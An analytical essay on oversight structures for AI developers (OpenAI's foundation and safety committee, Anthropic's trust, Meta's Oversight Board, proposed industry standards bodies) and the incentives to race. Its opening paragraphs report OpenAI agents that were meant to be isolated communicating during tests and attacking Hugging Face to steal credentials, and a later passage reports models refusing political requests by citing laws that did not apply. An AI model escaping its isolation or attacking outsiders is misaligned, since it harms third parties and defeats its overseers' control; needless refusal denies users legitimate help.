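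A more severe challenge came in the summer of 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate during tests. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole internal credentials. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had connected suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop the tests. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

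It isn't publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. Its right to halt releases was of little use, because the models did the damage before release. Its authority also covers development, so it could perhaps have stopped the tests, but only if it had known about them. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has any staff of its own. The attack supports the argument, made in an earlier Lawfare article, that independent safety functions are ineffective if they operate only at board level, and that a company also needs them among its working teams.

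In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organisations would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on secure access, conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These assessors could give the committee much of the information it lacks if they report to it as well as to the managers whose work they examine.

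The committee's independence is harder to fix. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that the boards of the foundation and the company were almost identical at the time of the conversion. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who sat only on the foundation's board. It met that deadline in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's trust. But *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, counts only two such directors out of 11. The foundation would therefore need the votes of directors who also sit on the company's board to overrule the company.

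Some directors also have commercial ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI. These ties are a reason to want more directors without them, though they don't prove that anyone decided badly.

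In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wants outsiders to judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. The committee still has a lot to publish before outsiders can do this.

The next threat to the structure may be a stock-market listing, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the foundation's Class N rights and the committee's contract would remain in force after a listing. The coalition also noted in its November 2025 update that the foundation's right to remove directors isn't exclusive, so others could dismiss a director the foundation wanted to keep, though only the foundation could appoint the replacement.

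### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust relies on the same power of appointment, but no charity owns the company. The trust holds Class T shares, a special class that exists to elect directors. Under the plan Anthropic published in 2023, the trust would at first elect one of five directors, then gain the right to elect a majority as time passed and the company raised more money. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors.

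Yoshino and Lemos (2026) report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that directors appointed by the trust held a majority of the board by July 2026. They call the trust "genuinely innovative" but criticise how little the public knows about it. When they wrote, its governing agreement was unpublished, and outsiders had too little information to tell whether the trustees had ever opposed the executives.

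Yoshino and Lemos also object to the trustees' one-year terms. Short terms make it easy to replace a careless trustee, but also an inconvenient one. Because the trustees elect each other, this danger comes more from their colleagues than from the company. Within a year, the other trustees could replace someone who disagreed with them, without having to give a reason.

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. There is a reasonable case for this, since the trust is an experiment and nobody else could correct trustees who behaved foolishly. But investors who want faster releases are among the people the trust might have to resist. Its protection therefore depends on how large the majority must be and who can vote. Yoshino and Lemos describe these override powers as little understood.

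Anthropic's registration statement for public investors has clarified part of the structure, including how much say the founders have over the directors whom the trust doesn't elect. A listed company must also publish its charter and disclose arrangements that affect who controls it. These disclosures should show more clearly what the trust is allowed to do, but they probably won't include the trustees' private disagreements with management, which would be better evidence of whether the trust works.

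Anthropic's trust has no general right to block a release. If the trustees objected to one, they would normally have to persuade the directors or replace them. The main exception is that Anthropic's own scaling policy sometimes requires the trustees' approval. Anthropic can rewrite that policy, so this approval right is weaker than the one OpenAI's committee holds by contract.

### No seats for stakeholders

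Neither structure is a multi-stakeholder body, because neither company reserves a seat for users, ordinary staff or anyone else its models affect. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation's directors after the conversion included a retired general, a former chief executive of a health foundation and several business leaders. No part of the public chose these directors or can remove them, though they may well care about its interests.

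OpenAI came closer to including other groups when it set up a temporary commission with members such as the labour activist Dolores Huerta. The commission advised on the nonprofit's charitable giving and had no say over OpenAI's models.

The legal form of both companies may not make up for this. They are public benefit corporations, whose directors can't consider profit alone, but Delaware law does not set weights for the interests the directors must balance.

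Most people affected by a company also have no legal way to enforce the duty. Only stockholders can sue over how the directors balance the interests, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A user harmed by a model might sue for the injury, but not because the directors gave users too little weight. If a stockholder sues, the court will accept the directors' decision as long as they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve. The Conversation adds that the board decides how to weigh the interests and what to report about the company's benefits and harms.

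The law allows directors to put safety first but does very little to require it, much like the constituency statutes that Bebchuk and Tallarita studied. Suppose directors delay a model by two months because they think it could help people make weapons, and the company loses $3 billion in sales. Their duty to the public helps protect them from stockholders who object to the lost sales. If they release the model on time instead, the same duty rarely gives anyone a way to stop them.

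A stock-market listing would give stockholders slightly more legal power. In a private company worth $500 billion, a stockholder would need shares worth $10 billion to sue. After a listing, $2 million would be enough, so a small fund that cared about safety could bring a case. The court would still judge the company's directors by a lenient standard.

OpenAI's safety conditions are firmer because they remove the balancing of goals and let a public official enforce them. *OpenAI Report Card* says that California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face attack. However, the conditions apply only to OpenAI, and their enforcement depends on each new attorney general's effort.

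### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. The board is older than any of the AI structures and has published far more about its work. It describes itself as 20 experts from around the world who make binding decisions on individual content and advisory recommendations on policy (Oversight Board (2026)). Its members are experts rather than delegates of stakeholder groups, so it isn't a multi-stakeholder body either.

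Meta funds the board through a trust, to which it gave $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take back money it has already given, so it can't punish the board by suddenly withdrawing those funds, but the board still depends on Meta's willingness to give more.

Meta's Oversight Board has narrow binding power. If it rules that a post must go back up, Meta has to restore it. In 2021 the board reviewed Facebook's indefinite suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol. It upheld the suspension but found that the company's rules didn't allow an indefinite one, and told the company to choose a proper penalty within six months. This left the hardest part of the decision to the company, which settled on a two-year suspension.

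Meta has much more freedom on policy. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for making the changes hastily, but it had no power to stop them.

Yoshino and Lemos, both members of Meta's Oversight Board, report that it has made more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. In Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) gives a similar total of 326 recommendations that the company had answered by December 2025. The 75% figure is harder to interpret because it combines full and partial adoption, and counts a recommendation to translate a set of rules the same as one to change them. Meta may also be more willing to accept the recommendations that are least burdensome.

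Meta's Oversight Board has published 200 decisions since January 2021, or about three a month. When the first members were named, EFF, a digital rights group, predicted that the board would make little difference because it would hear only a tiny percentage of disputes. EFF also criticised the number of Americans, a quarter of the first members, because many of the people harmed by bad moderation live elsewhere. A later news article, *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, notes that decisions can take months and that Meta has always controlled how much influence the board has.

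These criticisms are fair, but a small number of cases can still matter if Meta applies the reasoning to similar posts. The published opinions also let outsiders see where the board and the company disagree. One of the board's founding members, writing in Just Security, admits the board has flaws but defends it as one layer of accountability that should work alongside watchdogs, academic labs and councils of users. That role seems more realistic than controlling the company by itself.

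### The board's members on AI

In 2026 several members proposed similar oversight for AI developers. Yoshino and Lemos want independent overseers from many parts of the world, standards that the company can't change for its own convenience, and published decisions. To protect the overseers, they recommend funding that the company can't revoke and fixed, staggered terms, with dismissal only for cause. Some decisions would be binding and others advisory, and the company would have to respond publicly to both.

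This list is demanding for the existing structures. OpenAI's committee can make binding decisions but doesn't have to publish them. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models, which could serve as a standard, but Yoshino and Lemos cite their colleague Suzanne Nossel's criticism that it has no enforcement mechanism and doesn't recognise the rights of users. In *Tying Tech to the Mast* (September 2026), Nossel draws on her experience at Meta's Oversight Board to assess what AI oversight would need. The whole board addressed AI developers on 1 October in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

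The members have relevant experience and an interest in the outcome. Their board would like to work with other companies, but none had publicly shown interest by July 2026, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. The board went ahead without them, asking ten models for political criticism such as protest materials. It found that the models were more likely to advise against protest when the government in question restricted speech. Some cited local laws when refusing, although the researchers were in Australia, where those laws didn't apply. An outside body can evidently learn something useful without a company's cooperation, but the board had no formal way to make the developers respond.

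Yoshino and Lemos accept that content moderation and AI raise different technical questions, but argue that the problem of constraining private power is the same. The differences may matter more than they suggest. Meta's board usually reviews a single post after someone complains, and Meta can restore a post it wrongly deleted. Reviewing a dangerous model months after its release would often be too late. Their design would suit decisions that a company can reverse, such as an account ban or a refusal to discuss a political subject. To review releases, overseers would need access to the model beforehand, technical staff and a deadline for deciding. They might also have to leave dangerous details out of their published reasons.

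### The committees in the White House Accord

Two days before the board's open letter, six companies agreed to a different approach in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and designate an independent committee of its board. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and ensures that the company fixes any problems they find.

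This would be an improvement for some developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against practices from older high-risk industries. The median score for risk governance was 20%, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Many frameworks didn't make clear who made the final decision or held a veto. The scores measure what companies had written down, so actual practice may have been better or worse.

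The Accord gives the committees few important powers. It doesn't mention a right to stop a release or publish a report, and it doesn't define "independent". Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, as Google's two founders do at its parent company. At either company, the people a committee oversees would be able to replace the directors on it.

President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. National Law Review points out that the Accord has no penalties, no supervising agency and no technical standards for the auditors. A company that missed a commitment would face bad publicity and perhaps anger from the White House.

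The companies' first deadlines fall at the end of December. By then, they must hire their auditors, form the internal teams and announce how they will put their controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later, which is also the target for the board committees' first meetings, so the auditors may start work before there is a committee to receive their reports.

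Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. The Accord provides no place within the six companies for users, workers, communities near data centres or people in other countries. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a separate federal task force that will work with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities by around the start of February. By then the companies should have chosen their auditors and the directors who will oversee them.

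## Industry-wide bodies: who pays, what they may see and whether they can bind rivals

Even the strongest of these committees can slow only its own company. If OpenAI's committee held a model back for two months, Google and Anthropic could spend those months winning its customers. A body that covered several developers could protect the careful ones from this disadvantage, but it would need to see what all of them were doing and impose penalties strong enough to deter them from breaking the rules.

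### Why each company would rather race

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to wait for more safety work or race ahead. The numbers are invented, with A's result first, and higher numbers are better for a company.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by waiting. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited.

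A body with power over both companies could change the result by fining a company that races. Racing gains a company exactly 1 in either case, so any fine larger than 1 makes waiting the better choice. If the body catches a racing company only half the time, the fine has to be larger than 2.

The companies might also restrain each other without a fine if they face the same choice every quarter. Suppose each waits until it sees the other race, and then races for good. If a company values a result next quarter at a fraction d of the same result now, it gets 3/(1 − d) when both wait forever. Racing gets it 4 now and 1 in every later quarter, or 4 + d/(1 − d). Waiting is at least as good when d is 1/3 or more, which isn't demanding. But if a company can race in secret for a year before its rival notices, d has to be at least 0.76. The threat of retaliation fails if a short lead could become permanent,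 which some people fear will happen once AI can build its own successors.

In July 2026, 1,171 people at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) distinguished steps Anthropic could take alone, such as giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee, from limits on the pace of progress, which he said required coordination. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that all four of the biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period.

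A company can evidently slow down alone for a while, but its rivals don't have to join in. Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. A limit on every developer would probably suit whichever one was ahead.

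The actual payoffs may also favor racing less than those in the table. If a company that raced while the other waited earned only 2.5, perhaps because an accident would ruin it too, each company would prefer to wait as long as it trusted the other to wait. The companies would then need inspectors more than fines.

### Three older bodies

Three American bodies have dealt with these problems in different ways.

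| | FINRA | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Prince William Sound citizens' council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Brokerage firms | Nuclear operators | The oil industry |
| Who has seats | 11 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive | Industry executives | Local communities and groups with an interest in the sound |
| What it can see | Any member's records | Plants and staff, in confidence | The oil terminal, on the same terms as regulators |
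| What it can do | Fine, suspend or expel | Give ratings that affect insurance costs | Publish advice |
| Who is covered | Nearly all brokers, by law | All US operators, voluntarily | One terminal and the tankers that use it |

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation that polices more than 3,000 brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. Federal law requires nearly all firms that deal with the public to be members, so a firm can't gain an advantage by refusing to join.

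FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors. However, the board appoints the public governors itself, while member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes a concern about "composition drift", in which public members develop conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities.

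Critics have long accused FINRA of leniency. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, has said some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay a multimillion-dollar fine now and then than to comply. In the example above, this would mean that the fine is smaller than the gain from racing. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which studied FINRA's power to label high-risk firms "restricted". FINRA labelled none in the first year, though SLCG thought at least 13 qualified. SLCG isn't neutral, since it advises law firms that handle securities cases, but it is still surprising that FINRA didn't label any firms.

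FINRA's strongest sanction, expulsion, has also been challenged as unconstitutional. Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA was trying to expel, argued that the government can't give such power to a private body. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that Alpine would probably win part of this argument, and barred FINRA from expelling it until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025. The ruling leaves most of FINRA's work intact, but a private body with the power to block AI models could face a similar limit. If a block couldn't take effect until a federal agency had reviewed it, the agency would need to act within days.

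### Inspection by rivals

The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Teams that include staff from other companies' plants visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and give the plant a rating. Executives meet with their peers and hear how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

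The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could turn the public against every plant. The law strengthens this shared interest by requiring every reactor operator to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. American utilities also mostly served separate regions when INPO began, so a company gained little from a neighbour's delay. Nuclear operators were therefore closer to the second version of the example, in which companies are willing to be careful if others are.

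INPO still needed a regulator's backing. Its peer pressure on the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania worked much better once the government had stopped the plant from earning money. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting enough change. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then condemned the company's management in unusually harsh terms, and the company's top executives soon left.

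Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Elon Musk wants AI developers to give competitors early access to their models to look for security risks. Rivals have the skills and the motivation to find faults. But they would also learn what a competitor was about to sell, and they could exaggerate a fault to delay its release. Insurance might be a better approach. If developers had to share the cost of any catastrophe that one of them caused, each would have a financial reason to worry about the least careful developer.

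INPO gives the public no seats and keeps its plant reports confidential. A campaign group sued for reports that INPO had shared with the regulator and lost in 1992, partly because the court accepted that companies might stop volunteering information if it became public. Confidentiality probably makes staff more candid, but people living near a plant can't tell whether its rating is good or bad.

### A citizens' council that the oil industry pays for

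In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council began work later that year, and a 1990 federal law gave such councils a legal basis. The council is a true multi-stakeholder body, since its members include towns, Alaska Native organisations, and fishing, tourism and environmental groups, and each chooses its own representative.

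Alyeska, the oil companies' joint pipeline operator, funds the council under a contract that lasts as long as oil flows through the pipeline. The contract initially paid about $2 million a year, and it guarantees the council's independence. The Coast Guard regularly checks that the council still represents the community. So industry can fund a body without controlling it, provided that the company can't stop paying when it dislikes the advice.

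The council can't order a tanker to stay in port, but it can hire scientists, publish their findings and lobby. It campaigned to keep two-tug escorts for tankers after the industry switched to double-hulled ships, and Congress made the escorts compulsory in 2010. Oil companies had less reason to fight hard over the council's independence because it couldn't stop their ships.

An AI version could give communities near data centres money to hire their own experts and a right to inspect the sites. It would be much less useful for release decisions, because advice would be too late if it arrived after the model's release.

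### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed in July 2026 a standards body for frontier models, based on FINRA. AI companies would provide most of the funding, which would have to be enough to hire top researchers and run large tests. Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*) that independent experts should hold most of the board's seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

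At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Models below the frontier, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt.

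The voluntary stage has the weakness shown in the two-company example, since a developer in a hurry can decline to take part. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the European code of practice, understands the pragmatic case for starting this way but wants a precise roadmap to compulsory review and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If the companies had to agree, they could put it off indefinitely. Congress could avoid this by setting a date in law.

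TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, as saying that international standards bodies in finance worked because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them. Wheeler also warns that a process limited to companies could let governments appear to be acting when they aren't. The article adds that the plan would leave the government's export-control powers in place, so officials could still freeze a model that had passed every test.

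The proposed tests cover cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards, but not equity or sustainability. Hassabis thinks every part of society must help answer the economic and philosophical questions, but he gives them no place in the reviews. There is a good argument for limiting the tests this way, since a release test comes too late to save electricity and a narrow mandate makes agreement easier, as in Cambridge.

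Equity is harder to leave out, because a body that controls releases also affects who gets access. Small companies and foreign customers would have to wait for its decisions, and neither group is guaranteed a seat on it. TechCentral, a South African publication, objects that no African government would have a voice in deciding which models reach its country. Nguyen and colleagues add that the public won't trust a body that tests for what companies and security agencies fear while ignoring jobs, privacy and inequality.

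### The authority that three companies are planning

Hassabis wanted his proposed body to start work by the end of 2026 with federal backing. The Trump administration considered a version under the SEC, but a draft executive order did not win enough internal support. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, attributes the stall to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it did more.

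OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies meant to proceed without government oversight and launch the body by early 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. There was no public sign of a launch by early December.

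The companies haven't settled who would join or whether the authority would run its own tests. Some people in the working group doubt that the Commerce Department's testing centre has the resources to assess the newest models, according to 李. The leaders and advisers under discussion include former officials from both parties, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and Paul Christiano of the OpenAI Foundation. None of the reported plans reserves seats for users, workers or affected communities.

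This design is weaker than each of the three older bodies in at least one important way. No law compels companies to join, as one does for FINRA, and no insurer or regulator backs its judgements, as they do for INPO. Companies would also found it and presumably pay for it, without the kind of permanent contract that protects the council in Alaska. The White House Accord might help, since its signatories have promised to hire auditors whom the authority could certify, but the Accord is voluntary too.

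Meta isn't expected to be in the first round of assessments. *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety, and that Meta thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta's principle works reasonably well when a bad product mainly hurts the customers who bought it, since they can leave, but it works badly when the product harms an outsider, as happened to Hugging Face.

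Meta is right to worry about who writes the rules, though. Three leading companies would define which models count as frontier and what their competitors must prove. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, makes a similar complaint in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He calls Amodei's proposals for legislation "regulatory capture", because big developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than companies that make many small models. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would address much of this complaint, but it wouldn't help a new company whose models were about to reach the frontier.

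### Paying for tests without buying the result

Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to bond issuers paying credit-rating agencies to rate their bonds, which damaged trust in the ratings during the 2008 financial crisis. Their main remedy is to separate three functions and fund each differently. Only neutral sources outside the industry would fund the standards for what counts as safe. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the tests, perhaps with a defence research organisation such as RAND working alongside a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

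This would stop a company from paying for a lower pass mark. It may be stricter than necessary, since Alaska's council has stayed independent while funded by industry. Part of the trouble with credit ratings was that bond issuers could choose the agency they paid, so an agency that gave harsh ratings risked losing customers. A compulsory fee to a single body would remove that choice but, as FINRA's critics would point out, it wouldn't make the body strict.

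California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill stalled in the state Senate's appropriations committee that year.

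In the two-company example, a reward for waiting works as well as a fine for racing, so legal protection could have persuaded developers to take part without forcing them. But that protection would have made it harder for people harmed by a certified model to win compensation. With several certifiers, developers could also have looked for the most lenient. Calling the certifiers "multistakeholder" wouldn't have prevented either problem, though the state could have reduced the search for lenient certifiers by assigning one to each developer.

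Evaluators need access to models as much as they need money. Nguyen and colleagues note that evaluators currently see models at each company's discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. They propose putting access and multiyear funding in one agreement, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. Evaluators would also see models that the company uses internally but hasn't released. A review just before release would have come too late for Hugging Face.

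They also want reserved seats for allied governments and public interest organisations, and protected funding to study effects on rights such as privacy. These changes would make Hassabis's body more like a multi-stakeholder one, but would also give its board more to disagree about, so it would be sensible to let the technical staff apply the safety tests without a board vote each time.

### Whether deliberation can keep up

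Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, who takes a day to say hello in *The Lord of the Rings*. In four years, AI went from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at the leading companies. If a body takes longer to decide than a developer takes to build the next model, its decisions will always be about an outdated model.

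The objection is strong against some of the processes that people hold up as examples.

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's rule before a new frontier model may help with AI research | 14 days |
| Review under Hassabis's plan | Up to 30 days |
| Waiting period that Amodei wants in law | 60 to 90 days |
| Cambridge's first review of DNA research | 5 months |
| Drafting of the European code of practice | About 10 months |
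| Gap between assemblies of the Forest Stewardship Council | 3 years |

Google's four Gemini 4 releases came about eleven days apart on average. If each had needed a separate 30-day review, the body would have been reviewing nearly three Google models at any time, besides those of other companies. Reviews can overlap, so no release would have to wait more than 30 days, but the body would need several teams of testers. Closely related models might be able to share some tests.

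Hassabis does not explain whether a developer could release a model if the testers hadn't finished after 30 days. If so, a developer would gain by submitting a complicated model late or answering questions slowly. One remedy would be for the deadline to take effect only once the developer had supplied everything the testers asked for.

The table also mixes two kinds of work. The Cambridge board and the drafters of the European code were making rules, while the shorter reviews would apply rules to particular models. A body could spend months debating how much danger is acceptable and still need only days to check whether a model exceeds the limit. Both leading companies have proposed such limits. According to Ya Libnan, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. In *We Must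 Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to include speed limits that prevent AI from building its successors without people involved. The waiting period he proposes would give people time to study a new model before it helped build the next one.

Slow deliberation is much less of a problem if it happens before testing. Users, workers and residents could help set the limits, where their views about acceptable risk matter most, and leave the tests to specialists. The body would still need a way to handle surprises. For example, it could let its technical staff hold back any model for a month and require the members to meet within that month to extend or end the hold.

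Nobody yet knows how to measure the danger well. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models soon reach the top of existing tests and can change after they pass, so they would rather certify a company's procedures and its continuous monitoring than a single result. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every quarter. Each update would in effect change the limit by changing what counts as a pass, so the members would need to check that the new test was at least as strict as the old one, or the specialists would in practice be setting the level of risk.

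### Rivals, secrets and developers abroad

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, even those made for a good reason. A professional society of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. An agreement to use the same safety test is much easier to justify than an agreement to delay products, which resembles what a cartel does to raise prices.

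The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* says it is unclear whether antitrust enforcers would allow companies to coordinate their pace. Amodei says that some useful coordination is legally challenging and will need government support. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both can be right, since OpenAI can improve its own safety without asking anyone, but an authority without government oversight would struggle to enforce a shared limit on the pace of development. Congress could exempt such limits from antitrust law, ideally on condition that a public agency approved them and that companies didn't discuss prices.

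Secrecy makes it harder to include ordinary people. Nguyen and colleagues observe that a body that could examine every leading model before release would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for a small group with security clearance. Most members could work from the ratings, but at least one or two of the public's representatives should have clearance so they can check that the secret findings support those ratings. Officials also tend to classify more than they need to, which is a reason to define the levels before the first alarming discovery.

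The hardest rivals to bind are in other countries. A compulsory US test would apply to Chinese companies that wanted to sell to Americans. But regulators couldn't use it to recall an open-weight model, and Kahn points out that it wouldn't cover a model that a foreign government built for its own military. Amodei thinks US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed the next American model by all 90 days and Chinese developers kept working, it would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead.

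Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the September calls for a slowdown. Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two countries have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

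In November, Canada, five other countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta hadn't signed and that it wasn't clear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, considers a binding treaty on the pace of AI unlikely soon and proposes an international standards body as a realistic first step. The body could start with dangers that every government has reason to fear, such as models that help terrorists make biological weapons. A country loses less by waiting when its rivals wait too, and inspectors from several countries would find a narrow ban easier to check than a general promise to go slower.

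## What studies have measured about the effects of stakeholder bodies

Most of the bodies proposed for AI don't exist yet, so nobody can measure their effects. Researchers have measured the effects of similar bodies in other fields, where outsiders held varying amounts of power. German workers had votes on company boards. American environmental and industry groups helped write regulations, and advisers to the US drug regulator could only make recommendations. The weakest bodies had power only over companies that chose to join.

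### Worker directors in Germany

A large German company has an executive board, which runs it, and a supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the executives and helps decide major matters such as large investments. Until 1994, almost every stock corporation, whatever its size, had to let workers elect a third of its supervisory board. A law then ended this requirement for corporations founded on or after 10 August 1994, unless they had more than 500 employees. Older corporations had to keep their worker directors. The cut-off was a last-minute political compromise, so companies had little chance to plan around it.

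*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared stock corporations founded in the two years before the cut-off with those founded in the two years after it. This is much closer to an experiment than comparing companies that chose to include workers with companies that didn't. The study also used limited liability companies, whose rules stayed the same, as a check.

| Outcome | Companies with worker directors, compared with those without | Precision |
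|---|---|---|
| Pay, adjusted for who works there | 0.4% to 2.3% higher | The main estimates rule out a gain above about 4% |
| Value added per worker | 2% to 8% higher | Could be roughly 20% lower or 30% higher |
| Fixed assets per worker | About 56% to 80% higher | Unlikely to be chance, but the true gap could be much smaller |
| Profit | No measurable difference | The data leave out dividends |

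Fixed assets include buildings, equipment and patents. In 1979 Jensen, who later argued for a single corporate objective, and William Meckling predicted that workers with this kind of power would consume a company's assets and scare off investors. The German companies show no sign of this. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment*, which summarises an earlier version of the research, also reports that worker directors did not appear to make it harder to raise money from outside.

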